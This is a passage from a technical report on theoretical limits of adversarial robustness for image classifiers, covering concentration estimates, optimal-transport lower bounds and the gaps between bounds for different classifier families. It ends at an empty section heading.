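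A classifier that makes some errors can also avoid being fragile if the data don't concentrate. Handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region for MNIST, a standard set of digit images, by cutting off the most extreme 1% of images along a direction of high variance. The average distance from an image to this region is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a risk of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. So errors on MNIST don't have to be as close as this network's when the risk is about 1%, although nobody had trained a classifier whose errors formed such a region.

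### Measuring concentration in photographs

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of construction into a general method. It defines intrinsic robustness as the highest adversarial robustness (1 minus adversarial risk) of any classifier with a risk of at least α. Finding it means finding the region of probability at least α that has the smallest probability after being enlarged by ε. Every region is the error region of some classifier, since a classifier can give the true label outside the region and a wrong label inside. The smallest enlarged probability therefore gives the exact limit for classifiers with a risk of at least α, though building the best one may require knowing every true label.

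The method searches a restricted collection of regions and counts the images in each region before and after enlarging it. Any region it finds shows that a classifier could have an adversarial risk as low as the share of images in the enlarged region. Apart from sampling error, the method can therefore overestimate the lowest possible risk but not underestimate it, and a better search can only reduce the estimate. A low estimate can show that concentration does not force a high adversarial risk, but a high estimate, unlike a proved bound, can't show that it does.

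For ℓ∞ perturbations, the 2019 search covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, it found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images, which rose to 18.1% when the region was expanded by 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that such estimates converge to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but their theorem requires the number of images to be at least the fourth power of the number of boxes. For 40 boxes, that is 2.56 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000, so the theorem does not guarantee that 18.1% is near the minimum.

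Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces and found much lower values:

| Data and budget | Minimum size of error region | After enlargement, boxes | After enlargement, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions, 1.0 | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
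| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

They chose half-spaces for several reasons. For some Gaussian distributions, a half-space is provably the best region. In the Gaussian test in the table, their search nearly reached the true minimum of 26.0%, while the boxes were far off. The distance from an image to a half-space $w \cdot x + b \le 0$ has a simple formula. In the ℓ∞ case, for any image outside the half-space, it is $(w \cdot x + b)$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Enlarging a half-space gives another half-space, which makes it easy to count the images inside exactly. Half-spaces are also simple enough that results on a sample carry over to new images with relatively few data. The search tries directions based on the principal components of the data (the directions of greatest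 variance) and sets $b$ so that the half-space contains the required share of images.

The figure of 6.3% is less surprising than it may seem, because under ℓ∞ perturbations of this size even pure noise would concentrate too little to force much adversarial risk. Suppose that a classifier errs exactly when one particular pixel is brighter than a threshold it exceeds in 5% of images. An adversary who may change each pixel by 8/255 can cause new errors only in images where that pixel is already within 8/255 of the threshold. If the pixel values were independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25, roughly that of CIFAR-10, the adversary would raise the error rate from 5% to 6.4%. By Prescott and colleagues' theorem, no other error region that starts at 5% would grow less.

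The difference between photographs and noise is clearer with Euclidean perturbations. At a budget of 0.49, any 5% error region in the independent Gaussian pixels would grow to at least 62%. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 study found a region that grew only from 5.1% to 5.8%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, so images differ greatly along a few directions, and a small perturbation can't move most images into a region at the far end of such a direction.

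On both measures, then, concentration alone does not force classifiers with a 5% risk to be fragile on CIFAR-10. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that concentration likely does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice. An apparent exception in the 2019 study was an adversarially trained network on MNIST at 0.3. Its adversarial risk was 10.7%, close to the estimated minimum of 8.3% for a similar ordinary risk, and the study interpreted this as a sign that the network was near the limit. The much lower half-space estimate for MNIST makes that unlikely.

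### Estimates that use the labels

The single-pixel classifier has an odd pattern of errors. It would mislabel a clear photograph of a horse because one pixel is bright. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that measured concentration allows any such pattern, because it depends only on the images, not on their labels. Their example is two equal Gaussian clusters, with points labelled by their side of the midpoint. The region that grows least is a half-space beyond one of the clusters, far from the boundary between them. Those inputs should be the easiest to classify, and an actual classifier should make its mistakes near the boundary, where a small perturbation matters more.

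To exclude implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans use CIFAR-10H, a data set in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is

$$1 - (\text{share choosing the official label}) + (\text{share choosing the most popular other label}).$$

If an image's official label is "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 25% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.55. The uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The average was below 0.1 for all test images and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models of the time got wrong.

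Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search for regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with a risk of at least 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best model in their comparison had a robust accuracy of 66%. At a risk of 5%, the estimated limit fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%.

The objection to the earlier estimates is sound, but the 82% figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from a greedy search that places boxes one at a time, and a better search could raise it, just as half-spaces raised the 2019 estimate. The large drop between 5% and 8% risk may also be partly due to the search. The uncertainty condition is mild, since a region can meet it if 8.5% of its images score 2 and the rest score 0. The resulting limit applies only to classifiers that make their mistakes on sufficiently ambiguous images,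 not to all imperfect classifiers.

Label uncertainty also suggests letting a classifier decline to answer on ambiguous images. When Zhang and Evans let one robust model abstain on the most uncertain 2% of the test images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Abstaining on 2% of the images could have raised it to 60.7% at most.

### Class separation and trained models

Concentration estimates assume that the classifier makes some errors. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues asked whether images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust (*A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, 2020). In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would therefore label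 every training image correctly under any perturbation smaller than 0.105.

This rules out overlapping classes as the reason for fragility on those images, but it is weak evidence about new ones. Giving each new CIFAR-10 photograph the label of the nearest image, measured pixel by pixel, is wrong more than half the time, and the distances in a finite sample don't show how close the classes come in the whole distribution.

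Trained models have moved closer to the estimated limits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained network from 2018 had a robust accuracy of 47%. The best model in Zhang and Evans's 2021 comparison reached 66%, and *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) reported about 75%. Later models may have done better. The 2024 figure is about 18 percentage points below the half-space estimate of 93.7%, which applies to classifiers with a risk of about 5%. It is 7 points below the label-based estimate for a risk of 8%.

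Part of the remaining gap may come from the difficulty of finding a robust classifier. The estimates of intrinsic robustness allow any classifier, including those that no learning method could produce from the available images. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems in which a robust classifier exists and could in principle be identified from enough samples, but algorithms that use only estimates of averages over the data (statistical queries) cannot find it efficiently. No one has shown that CIFAR-10 is such a problem.

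## Can the limit over all classifiers be computed exactly?

The limit can be computed exactly for a finite set of labelled inputs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the labelled data to find the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could have, including classifiers that make no ordinary errors. It uses the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack. Measured concentration, by contrast, requires an assumed minimum risk and, in its basic form, ignores the labels.

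### Conflicts and matchings

Two inputs with different labels conflict if the adversary can move both to the same point. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it must fail on at least one of them. If the adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, two inputs with different labels conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because both can then reach their midpoint.

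The conflict graph has a dot for every input and a line between each pair of conflicting inputs. With two classes, every line runs from one class to the other. A matching is a set of lines that share no dots. For each line in a matching, a classifier gets at least one of the two inputs wrong, and these errors all fall on different inputs. Every classifier therefore makes at least as many errors as there are lines in the largest matching.

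Some classifier fails on exactly as many inputs as the largest matching has lines. A cover is a set of inputs that includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest cover in a graph of this kind has as many members as the largest matching has lines. The classifier ignores the inputs in a smallest cover. The remaining inputs don't conflict, so no point is within the adversary's reach from two of them with different labels. The classifier gives every point within reach of a remaining input that input's label, and labels all other points arbitrarily. It can therefore fail only on inputs in the cover. If there are $n$ equally likely inputs and the largest matching has $m$ lines, the lowest possible adversarial risk is exactly $m/n$.

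Take six equally likely points on a number line, with class A at 0, 6 and 12 and class B at 4, 8 and 20.

| Budget ε | Conflicting pairs | Largest matching | Smallest cover | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 and 4, 6 and 8 | 1 line | 6 | 1/6 |
| 2.5 | 0 and 4, 6 and 4, 6 and 8, 12 and 8 | 2 lines | 4 and 8 | 1/3 |

At the smaller budget, both conflicts involve the point 6, so a classifier only has to get that point wrong. It can answer A below 2, B from 2 to 10, A from 10 to 16 and B above 16. At the larger budget, the best classifier answers A below 16 and B above, which gets 6 right but 4 and 8 wrong.

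That classifier mislabels 4 and 8 even when nobody perturbs them. A classifier that labels all six points correctly does worse against the adversary. Its adversarial risk is at least 1/2, because the points 4, 6 and 8 each lie within 2.5 of a point of the other class.

### From matchings to transport

When inputs are not equally likely, or the data follow a continuous distribution, optimal transport takes the place of matching. An optimal transport problem asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, given the cost of moving a unit of probability between any two places. Bhagoji and colleagues set the cost at 0 for two inputs that conflict and 1 for two that don't. If $C$ is the lowest total cost of turning one class into the other, and the classes are equally common, then

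$$\text{lowest adversarial risk} = \tfrac12\,(1 - C).$$

In the example with ε = 1.5, two of the three points in each class have no partner, so $C = 2/3$ and the risk is 1/6. Without an adversary, $C$ is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest ordinary risk. The theorem holds for very general spaces and attacks, and it guarantees that some classifier attains the minimum.

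*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) also expresses the two-class limit as a transport cost. It derives optimal transport plans and classifiers for normal, uniform and triangular distributions on a line, and calculates limits for several real data sets.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a way to find $C$ without constructing a transport plan. Any set of inputs from one class contains some share of that class and conflicts with some share of the other class. $C$ is the largest value, over all such sets, of the first share minus the second. In the example with ε = 2.5, the set containing all of class A conflicts with two thirds of class B, which gives the largest possible difference, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

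These formulas depend on how a conflict is defined. One of Dohmatob's inequalities pairs two inputs only if the adversary can move one all the way onto the other, so they must be within ε of each other instead of 2ε. The resulting bound is valid but can be too low. At ε = 2.5, it counts only the pairs that are 2 apart and gives 1/6 instead of 1/3. The 2ε threshold requires a point halfway between any two inputs, as in Euclidean space. Two bit strings that differ in an odd number of places have no such point.

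### Several classes

With three or more classes, considering only pairs of inputs is not enough to compute the limit exactly. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) use a conflict hypergraph, which records every set of inputs with different labels that the adversary can move to the same point. They allow classifiers to choose a label at random, with probabilities that depend on the input.

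Let $p_v$ be the probability of input $v$ in the data, and let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. The label probabilities at any point add up to 1, so the values of $q$ in a conflicting set can't add up to more than 1. The highest robust accuracy is

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every conflicting set } e,$$

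where a single input also counts as a set. Dai and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves every $q$ that meets these conditions, so solving this linear program gives the exact limit.

For example, three inputs, one from each of three equally common classes, could lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. Each pair conflicts once ε reaches 1, but the adversary can move all three to the centre only when ε reaches $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15.

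| Budget ε | Conflicts | Best $q$ for each input | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.15 | Every pair | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Above 1.15 | All three together | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, the classifier picks between the two possible labels at random, with equal probability, wherever two neighbourhoods overlap. A deterministic classifier can be right about only one of the three inputs, so its risk is 2/3. With three or more classes, the linear program is therefore exact for randomised classifiers but gives only a lower bound for deterministic ones, which they may not reach. With two classes, randomness makes no difference, because the classifier built from the smallest cover is deterministic.

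If one class makes up at least half of the data in such a triangle, the three-way conflict changes nothing, since always choosing that class is optimal in either case. (Dai and colleagues print the formulas for this example as losses, but they are accuracies.)

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, reach the same limit through a transport problem with one distribution for each class. They also describe it as a barycenter problem, in which the adversary moves the classes, within the budget, so that they overlap as much as possible. The best classifier then chooses the class with the most probability at each point, and its accuracy is the sum of these largest probabilities. In the triangle with ε = 1.1, the adversary sends half of each class to each of the two midpoints adjacent to it. Each midpoint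 then holds 1/6 from each of two classes, and the accuracy is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, as in the linear program.

### Truncation

With ten classes of 5,000 images each, about $10^{37}$ sets of inputs might conflict. Dai and colleagues therefore truncate the hypergraph, keeping only conflicts among at most $m$ inputs. Dropping a condition can only raise the accuracy the program allows, so the bound on adversarial risk may fall but remains valid. In the triangle, keeping only pairs gives 1/2 at every budget above 1, although the exact value rises to 2/3. The gap can be larger with more classes. If ten equally likely inputs from ten classes can all be perturbed to the same point, the exact risk is 0.9, but a program limited to pairs gives 0.5 and one limited to triples gives 0.67.

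Truncation can also be interpreted as a game that is easier for the classifier, because the adversary must give it the perturbed input and a list of $m$ labels that includes the correct one. When $m = 2$, a three-way conflict is no harder for the classifier than a two-way one.

To see how much truncation loses, Dai and colleagues also calculate an upper bound on the lowest risk. This bound generalises the Caro–Wei bound on the size of a set of unconnected points in a graph. On the image data they studied, the upper and lower bounds were nearly equal at budgets researchers use in practice. Combining the separate limits for every pair of classes gave a very loose bound.

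### Cross-entropy and other losses

Neural networks are rarely trained to minimise the number of errors, because this number doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

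Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, found the exact limit on this loss for two classes. The conditions on $q$ stay the same, and the objective becomes the average of $-\ln q_v$. For any permitted $q$, they construct a classifier that attains it. At each point, the classifier gives the first class the largest $q$ of any first-class input that the adversary could have moved there, and gives the second class the remaining probability.

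Cross-entropy is infinite if the right label gets a probability of zero, so the classifier that minimizes it must give the right label a positive probability at every input. In the six-point example with ε = 1.5, that probability is 1/3 at 6, 2/3 at 4 and 8, and 1 at the other points, and the average cross-entropy is 0.32. Choosing labels at random with these probabilities would give an adversarial risk of 0.22, which is above the limit of 0.17. Always choosing the more probable label reaches the limit.

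García Trillos and García Trillos extended exact bounds to many classes and many losses in October 2025. They write that, to their knowledge, this framework had covered only the error count, but the 2021 bound had already covered cross-entropy for two classes. Their main family of losses is

$$\ell_\alpha = \frac{1 - v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $v$ is the probability of the right label. At α = 0 this is $1 - v$, the probability of an error, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. If the adversary has a fixed budget, every member of the family leads to the same conditions on the probabilities, and only the objective changes. Their general theorem also covers adversaries who pay a price for each perturbation, and losses such as the squared error, which depend on the probabilities of all the labels.

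For a given $v$, the loss rises with α, so the limit for one α is also a lower bound for any larger α, though usually not a sharp one. A classifier that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 0.67 for α = 0, 0.96 for α = 0.75 and 1.10 for cross-entropy.

In their first experiment, García Trillos and García Trillos drew 20 points from each of three Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with standard deviation 1 in each direction. As the budget grew, the lowest risk rose from near zero to that of a classifier that can't distinguish the three labels, 0.67 for the error count and 1.10 for cross-entropy. At ε = 1, the best classifiers for the two losses differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the borders between clusters, where the cross-entropy classifier tended to give more weight to a point's own label.

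The second experiment used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with Euclidean and per-pixel budgets, and included only conflicts among at most two or at most three classes. Allowing three gave higher bounds, but only slightly higher at small budgets. The restriction matters more at large budgets. A probability of 1/3 for every correct label meets all the conditions on sets of up to three inputs, so the truncated cross-entropy bound can't exceed $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If the adversary can make all four digits indistinguishable, the exact limit is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

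For large per-pixel budgets, the solver didn't converge on the cross-entropy problem within the step limit. García Trillos and García Trillos suggest using an intermediate value such as α = 0.75 here, because it gives a tighter bound on cross-entropy than the error count does.

### How far trained networks were from the limit

The 2019 paper compared the exact limit with neural networks on two classes from each of three image sets: the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. The calculation used 2,000 training images per class and measured the budget in Euclidean distance. The networks were trained adversarially, on images perturbed to mislead them. As the budget grew, the gap between the networks and the limit widened, especially on CIFAR-10. Above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, training no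 longer converged.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because many perturbed images lie close to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images per class, the 2021 paper found a positive limit only above a budget of about 4.0. Some classifier therefore resists every permitted perturbation of these training images at budgets between 1.5 and 4.0, but adversarial training didn't find one, so conflicts between images can't explain the failure. On MNIST, by contrast, the limit becomes positive at a budget of about 3.0, which is smaller than the budget at which training fails.

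The 2021 paper also gives cross-entropy values for Fashion-MNIST. The network is a ResNet-18, and all figures are losses on the training images. (The caption of the paper's table calls them accuracies, but the text treats them as losses.)

| Budget ε | Adversarial training | Training with softened labels | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| 5.0 | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |

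Ordinary adversarial training is 12% to 14% above the limit. Training with softened labels, which come from the exact calculation, removes about half or more of this gap. Instead of a fixed label, the network learns to match the best classifier's probabilities, with a minimum for the right label. Without softened labels, a larger network, ResNet-101, reached 0.42 at a budget of 5.0. Trying more than 15 activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, made little difference.

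For CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy gap was much larger, even at moderate budgets. The gap in the number of errors was also much larger on all three data sets. The 2021 paper argues that the gap in errors can't be due only to training with cross-entropy when the goal is to avoid errors, because the networks also fall short of the limit on cross-entropy itself. Stronger attacks might find more errors, so the true gaps may be wider.

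When Dai and colleagues included all the classes, they found a far larger gap than in the two-class comparisons. These comparisons are from 2019 to 2023, and later networks may have narrowed the gaps.

### What a sample says about new data

These calculations give the exact limit for the images used, but the limit for the distribution those images come from can be much higher. In CIFAR-10, training images with different labels are too far apart to conflict at the usual per-pixel budget of 8/255, so the exact limit on the training set is zero. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image reaches this limit but often misclassifies new images.

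This is even clearer in an artificial case where inputs come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a coin toss decides each label. Every classifier gets half of new inputs wrong, even without an adversary. But two random inputs are about 78 apart, so a sample with 5,000 inputs per class will typically have no conflicts until the budget reaches about 36. Below that budget, the sample limit is zero, although the population limit is at least 50%.

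The sample limit is on average no higher than the population limit, though it can be higher for a particular sample. This is because any fixed classifier has the same adversarial risk on average over random samples as on the population, and choosing the best classifier after seeing a sample can only lower the risk on that sample. A clearly positive limit on a large sample is therefore evidence that the population limit is positive too, but a sample limit of zero is no evidence that new data are easy to classify robustly.

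The 2021 experiments are consistent with this. On the image data, the computed limit rose with sample size because larger samples contain more conflicts. The paper also compared samples from two overlapping Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions with the known population limit. At small budgets, the samples had no conflicts even though the population limit was positive, and the gap between the sample and population limits grew with the number of dimensions.

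The comparisons with trained networks therefore show how well training fits a particular set of images. If a network falls short of the sample limit, some other classifier does better on those images, though it may do no better on new ones.

### How far the best boundary moves

The best classifier changed abruptly between the two budgets in the six-point example, but the change is gradual when the class distributions are smooth and the budgets are small. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) measures how far the decision regions of an optimally robust classifier can be from those of the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier because it gives each input its more probable label.

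For two classes, the theorem compares the Bayes classifier with any classifier that has the lowest adversarial risk at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, each point in one classifier's region for a class lies within a certain distance of the other classifier's region for that class. This distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. (For perturbations measured per pixel, the definition of smoothness changes and allows some shapes with corners.) The theorem requires the densities of the two classes to vary continuously and their difference to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The growth condition excludes regions where the classes are equally likely, since many very different classifiers would be equally accurate there.

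A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the two rates. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, the adversarial risk is the ordinary risk plus about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, weighted by how common inputs are there, so a shorter boundary helps. Cutting a corner at a distance $h$ from its tip shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $h$, which lowers the risk by about $\varepsilon h$. It also mislabels a region with an area of about $h^2$, where the class densities differ by about $h$, which adds about $h^3$ to the risk. The two effects balance when $h$ is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. On a smooth curve, moving a stretch of the boundary inwards by $h$ lowers the risk by about $\varepsilon h$ but also adds about $h^2$, so the best shift is about $\varepsilon$. Morris and colleagues give examples showing that neither rate can be improved in general.

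Earlier work by Morris and Murray gave a distance of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 0.99, so the estimate is almost uninformative. The new rate gives 0.1 before multiplying by the constant. But the constant depends on the data and typically grows with the dimension (in direct proportion when the boundary is smooth), so the theorem doesn't give a usable distance for real photographs.

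Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, which holds with high probability if the sample is large enough to represent the whole input space at a very fine scale. They require at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3d}$ samples in $d$ dimensions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about a million samples in two dimensions and $10^{2352}$ in 784 dimensions.

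## Does covering every classifier make a bound looser?

An upper bound on robustness that covers every classifier can't be lower than the robustness of the best one, so it may be well above what any linear classifier can achieve. It can still equal the best classifier's robustness exactly, and a bound proved only for a small family can be too loose to be useful. Three separate gaps determine how far a bound lies above what a family can achieve.

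The family gap is the difference between the limit over all classifiers and the limit over one family, such as linear classifiers. The proof gap is the difference between a proved bound and the actual limit for the classifiers and data the theorem covers. It is zero when every inequality in the proof is sharp. The model gap arises when the theorem's assumptions about the data are false, for example when the data don't come from the generator it assumes.

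Let $B$ be a bound proved for every classifier on modelled data, and let $L$ stand for a limit, either over all classifiers or over a family $F$. Then

$$B - L_F^{\text{real}} = \underbrace{\bigl(B - L_{\text{all}}^{\text{model}}\bigr)}_{\text{proof gap}} + \underbrace{\bigl(L_{\text{all}}^{\text{model}} - L_{\text{all}}^{\text{real}}\bigr)}_{\text{model gap}} + \underbrace{\bigl(L_{\text{all}}^{\text{real}} - L_F^{\text{real}}\bigr)}_{\text{family gap}}.$$

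The proof gap and the family gap are never negative. The model gap can have either sign, and if it is negative enough, $B$ falls below the true limit and is no longer a valid bound for the real data. (For adversarial risk, where a proved bound lies below the limit, all the signs reverse.)

Extending a theorem to a larger family of classifiers can raise but never lower the limit that the bound must stay above, so the family gap can't shrink. The proof gap depends on the argument, and the model gap depends on the assumptions about the data. Either of these two gaps may be smaller for the larger family.

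### The 2 × 2 line images

The line images of 2 × 2 pixels with an offset of $a = 0.05$ are simple enough to calculate each gap separately and exactly. Fawzi and colleagues give a limit of 0.10 for linear classifiers and describe a quadratic classifier with robustness 0.707. The limit over all classifiers that make no errors was calculated for this report.

Every vertical image lies $\sqrt{2 + 16a^2}$, or 1.428, from every horizontal one. An accurate classifier must change its label somewhere between the two images of each such pair, so its robustness is at most half of this distance:

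$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2 + 16a^2} = \sqrt{\tfrac12 + 4a^2} = 0.714.$$

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest of the four images, attains this value. If a perturbation $r$ moves a vertical image to a point labelled "horizontal", some horizontal image is at least as close to that point as the vertical one is. By the triangle inequality, the two images are at most $2\|r\|$ apart, so $r$ has length at least 0.714. The same argument works for the horizontal images.

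| Classifiers without errors | Limit | Proved bound | Proof gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Quadratic, as in the theorem with $K = 1$ | 0.707 to 0.714 | 2.19 | about 1.48 |
| All | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 |

The quadratic family has the loosest bound in the table. Turning an image black always reaches the boundary of such a classifier, so the bound rules out nothing, because it is larger than the average length of the images, 1.42. Without the unnecessary factor of 2 it would be 1.10, which is still too high to be useful.

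The bound of 0.714 holds for every classifier, including quadratic ones. The best available bound for a family of classifiers is the lowest of its own bound and the bounds for larger families that contain it, as long as they all apply to the same problem. A specialised theorem therefore improves on the general ones only if it gives a lower bound, as the linear theorem does here.

The family gap is 0.614 for linear classifiers. For quadratic classifiers with linear and constant terms it is zero. Number the pixels down the columns, as before, and take the score

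$$(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3) + 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2).$$

The product detects the direction of the line, and the second term uses the faint difference in brightness. The boundary points closest to each image are the midpoints between it and the images of the other class, so all four minimal perturbations have size 0.714. A deep network that makes no errors on these images can't have a higher average robustness than this quadratic classifier.

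The model gap arises if, for example, someone calculates the linear bound for an offset of 0.05 but the real images have a different offset.

| Real offset | Linear limit | Limit over all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.708 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.714 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.735 |

On this task, the linear bound is much more sensitive to a mistake about the data than the bound for all classifiers. If the real offset is 0.02, the linear bound of 0.10 is valid but loose. If the real offset is 0.10, the linear bound is false, because an accurate linear classifier can have a robustness of 0.20. The bound for all classifiers hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the direction of the lines.

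For average robustness, an allowance can make up for such a mistake. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on imperfect generators adds the average distance that the modelled images must move to match the real ones. Changing the offset from 0.05 to 0.10 moves every image by 0.10, and adding this to the linear bound gives 0.20, the correct limit. The classifier must also satisfy the theorem's condition on the modelled data, which isn't guaranteed when the condition is zero risk. Percentiles need a larger allowance, because with an average movement of 0.10, a tenth of the images could move by 1.0 while the rest don't move.

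### Gaussian classes with no family gap

Take two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The adversary can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, where ε is smaller than $\|\theta\|$. The lowest adversarial risk of any classifier is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|\theta\| - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

and a linear classifier attains it.

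Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general version in their 2019 paper by comparing a simple attack with a simple classifier. The attack moves every input a distance ε straight towards the other class's mean. The two classes are still Gaussian with the same spread, but each mean is now only $\|\theta\| - \varepsilon$ from the origin, and no classifier can tell them apart with a lower error than the formula gives. The simple classifier is linear, with a boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to $\theta$. An adversary succeeds against it only if the input is already on the wrong side or lies within ε of the boundary, and the same formula gives the probability of this.

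With $\|\theta\| = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and ε = 1, the lowest risk rises from 2.3% without an adversary to 15.9% with one. These figures are the same in 2 dimensions and in 2,000. No neural network, however large, can improve on the linear classifier here, so a bound that covers every classifier is no looser than one that covers only linear classifiers.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive the optimal classifiers differently, by combining the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which limits how small the error rates on two classes can both be, with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Half-spaces are optimal for both steps, so combining them does not loosen the bound.

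The analysis also covers classes of unequal size. Linear classifiers remain optimal, but the best boundary position now depends on the budget. The next example keeps the numbers above, except that the class with mean $\theta$ makes up 90% of the data.

| Boundary chosen for | Distance from origin, towards the rarer class | Risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.55 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
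| Lowest adversarial risk | 1.10 | 1.9% | 7.0% |

Each boundary is the best that any classifier can do by its own criterion, so the family gap is zero for both criteria. The trade-off therefore doesn't come from linear classifiers' lack of flexibility, and a richer family can't avoid it. Dobriban and colleagues point out that more data or computation can't either.

When the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one against Euclidean perturbations of size at most $\|\theta\|$. Dohmatob gives two Gaussians on a line with equal variance as an example in which the most accurate and most robust classifiers differ, but with equally common classes they differ only for larger budgets. At ε = 3 in the example above, the adversary defeats the threshold at the midpoint on 84% of inputs, while a constant classifier fails on only 50%.

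The two can also differ if the adversary's change to each coordinate is capped separately. Bhagoji and colleagues show that linear classifiers still reach the overall limit, but the best weights change because the adversary can cancel any coordinate in which the class means are too close. For example, let $\theta$ have one coordinate of 2 and a hundred coordinates of 0.2, with $\sigma = 1$. Without an adversary, the best classifier uses all 101 coordinates and has a risk of 0.23%. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.2, the best classifier uses only the large coordinate and has an adversarial risk of 3.6%, compared with 10.2% for the classifier that was best without an adversary. Both classifiers are linear, so the improvement comes from choosing better weights.

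Bounds that cover every classifier can still be very loose on these Gaussian classes if their proofs discard too much information about the data. Dohmatob derives two bounds of this kind. One uses only a Wasserstein distance $W$ between the classes, and in its simplest form it states that the adversarial risk is at least

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{W}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For the equally common classes above, $W$ is 4, so the bound is zero or negative until ε exceeds 4. The exact limit is 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. The other bound uses the probability that an input lies far from the centre of its class. In 100 dimensions, a typical input is about 10 from its centre, and this bound gives no information until ε reaches about 24. Some of the looseness comes from pairing inputs only if they are within ε of each other, instead of 2ε. Correcting this halves the required budgets to 2 and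 12. All the remaining looseness comes from the proofs, since the exact limit covers every classifier too. However, the cruder bounds also apply to data whose full distribution is unknown.

### Gaussian classes with a large family gap

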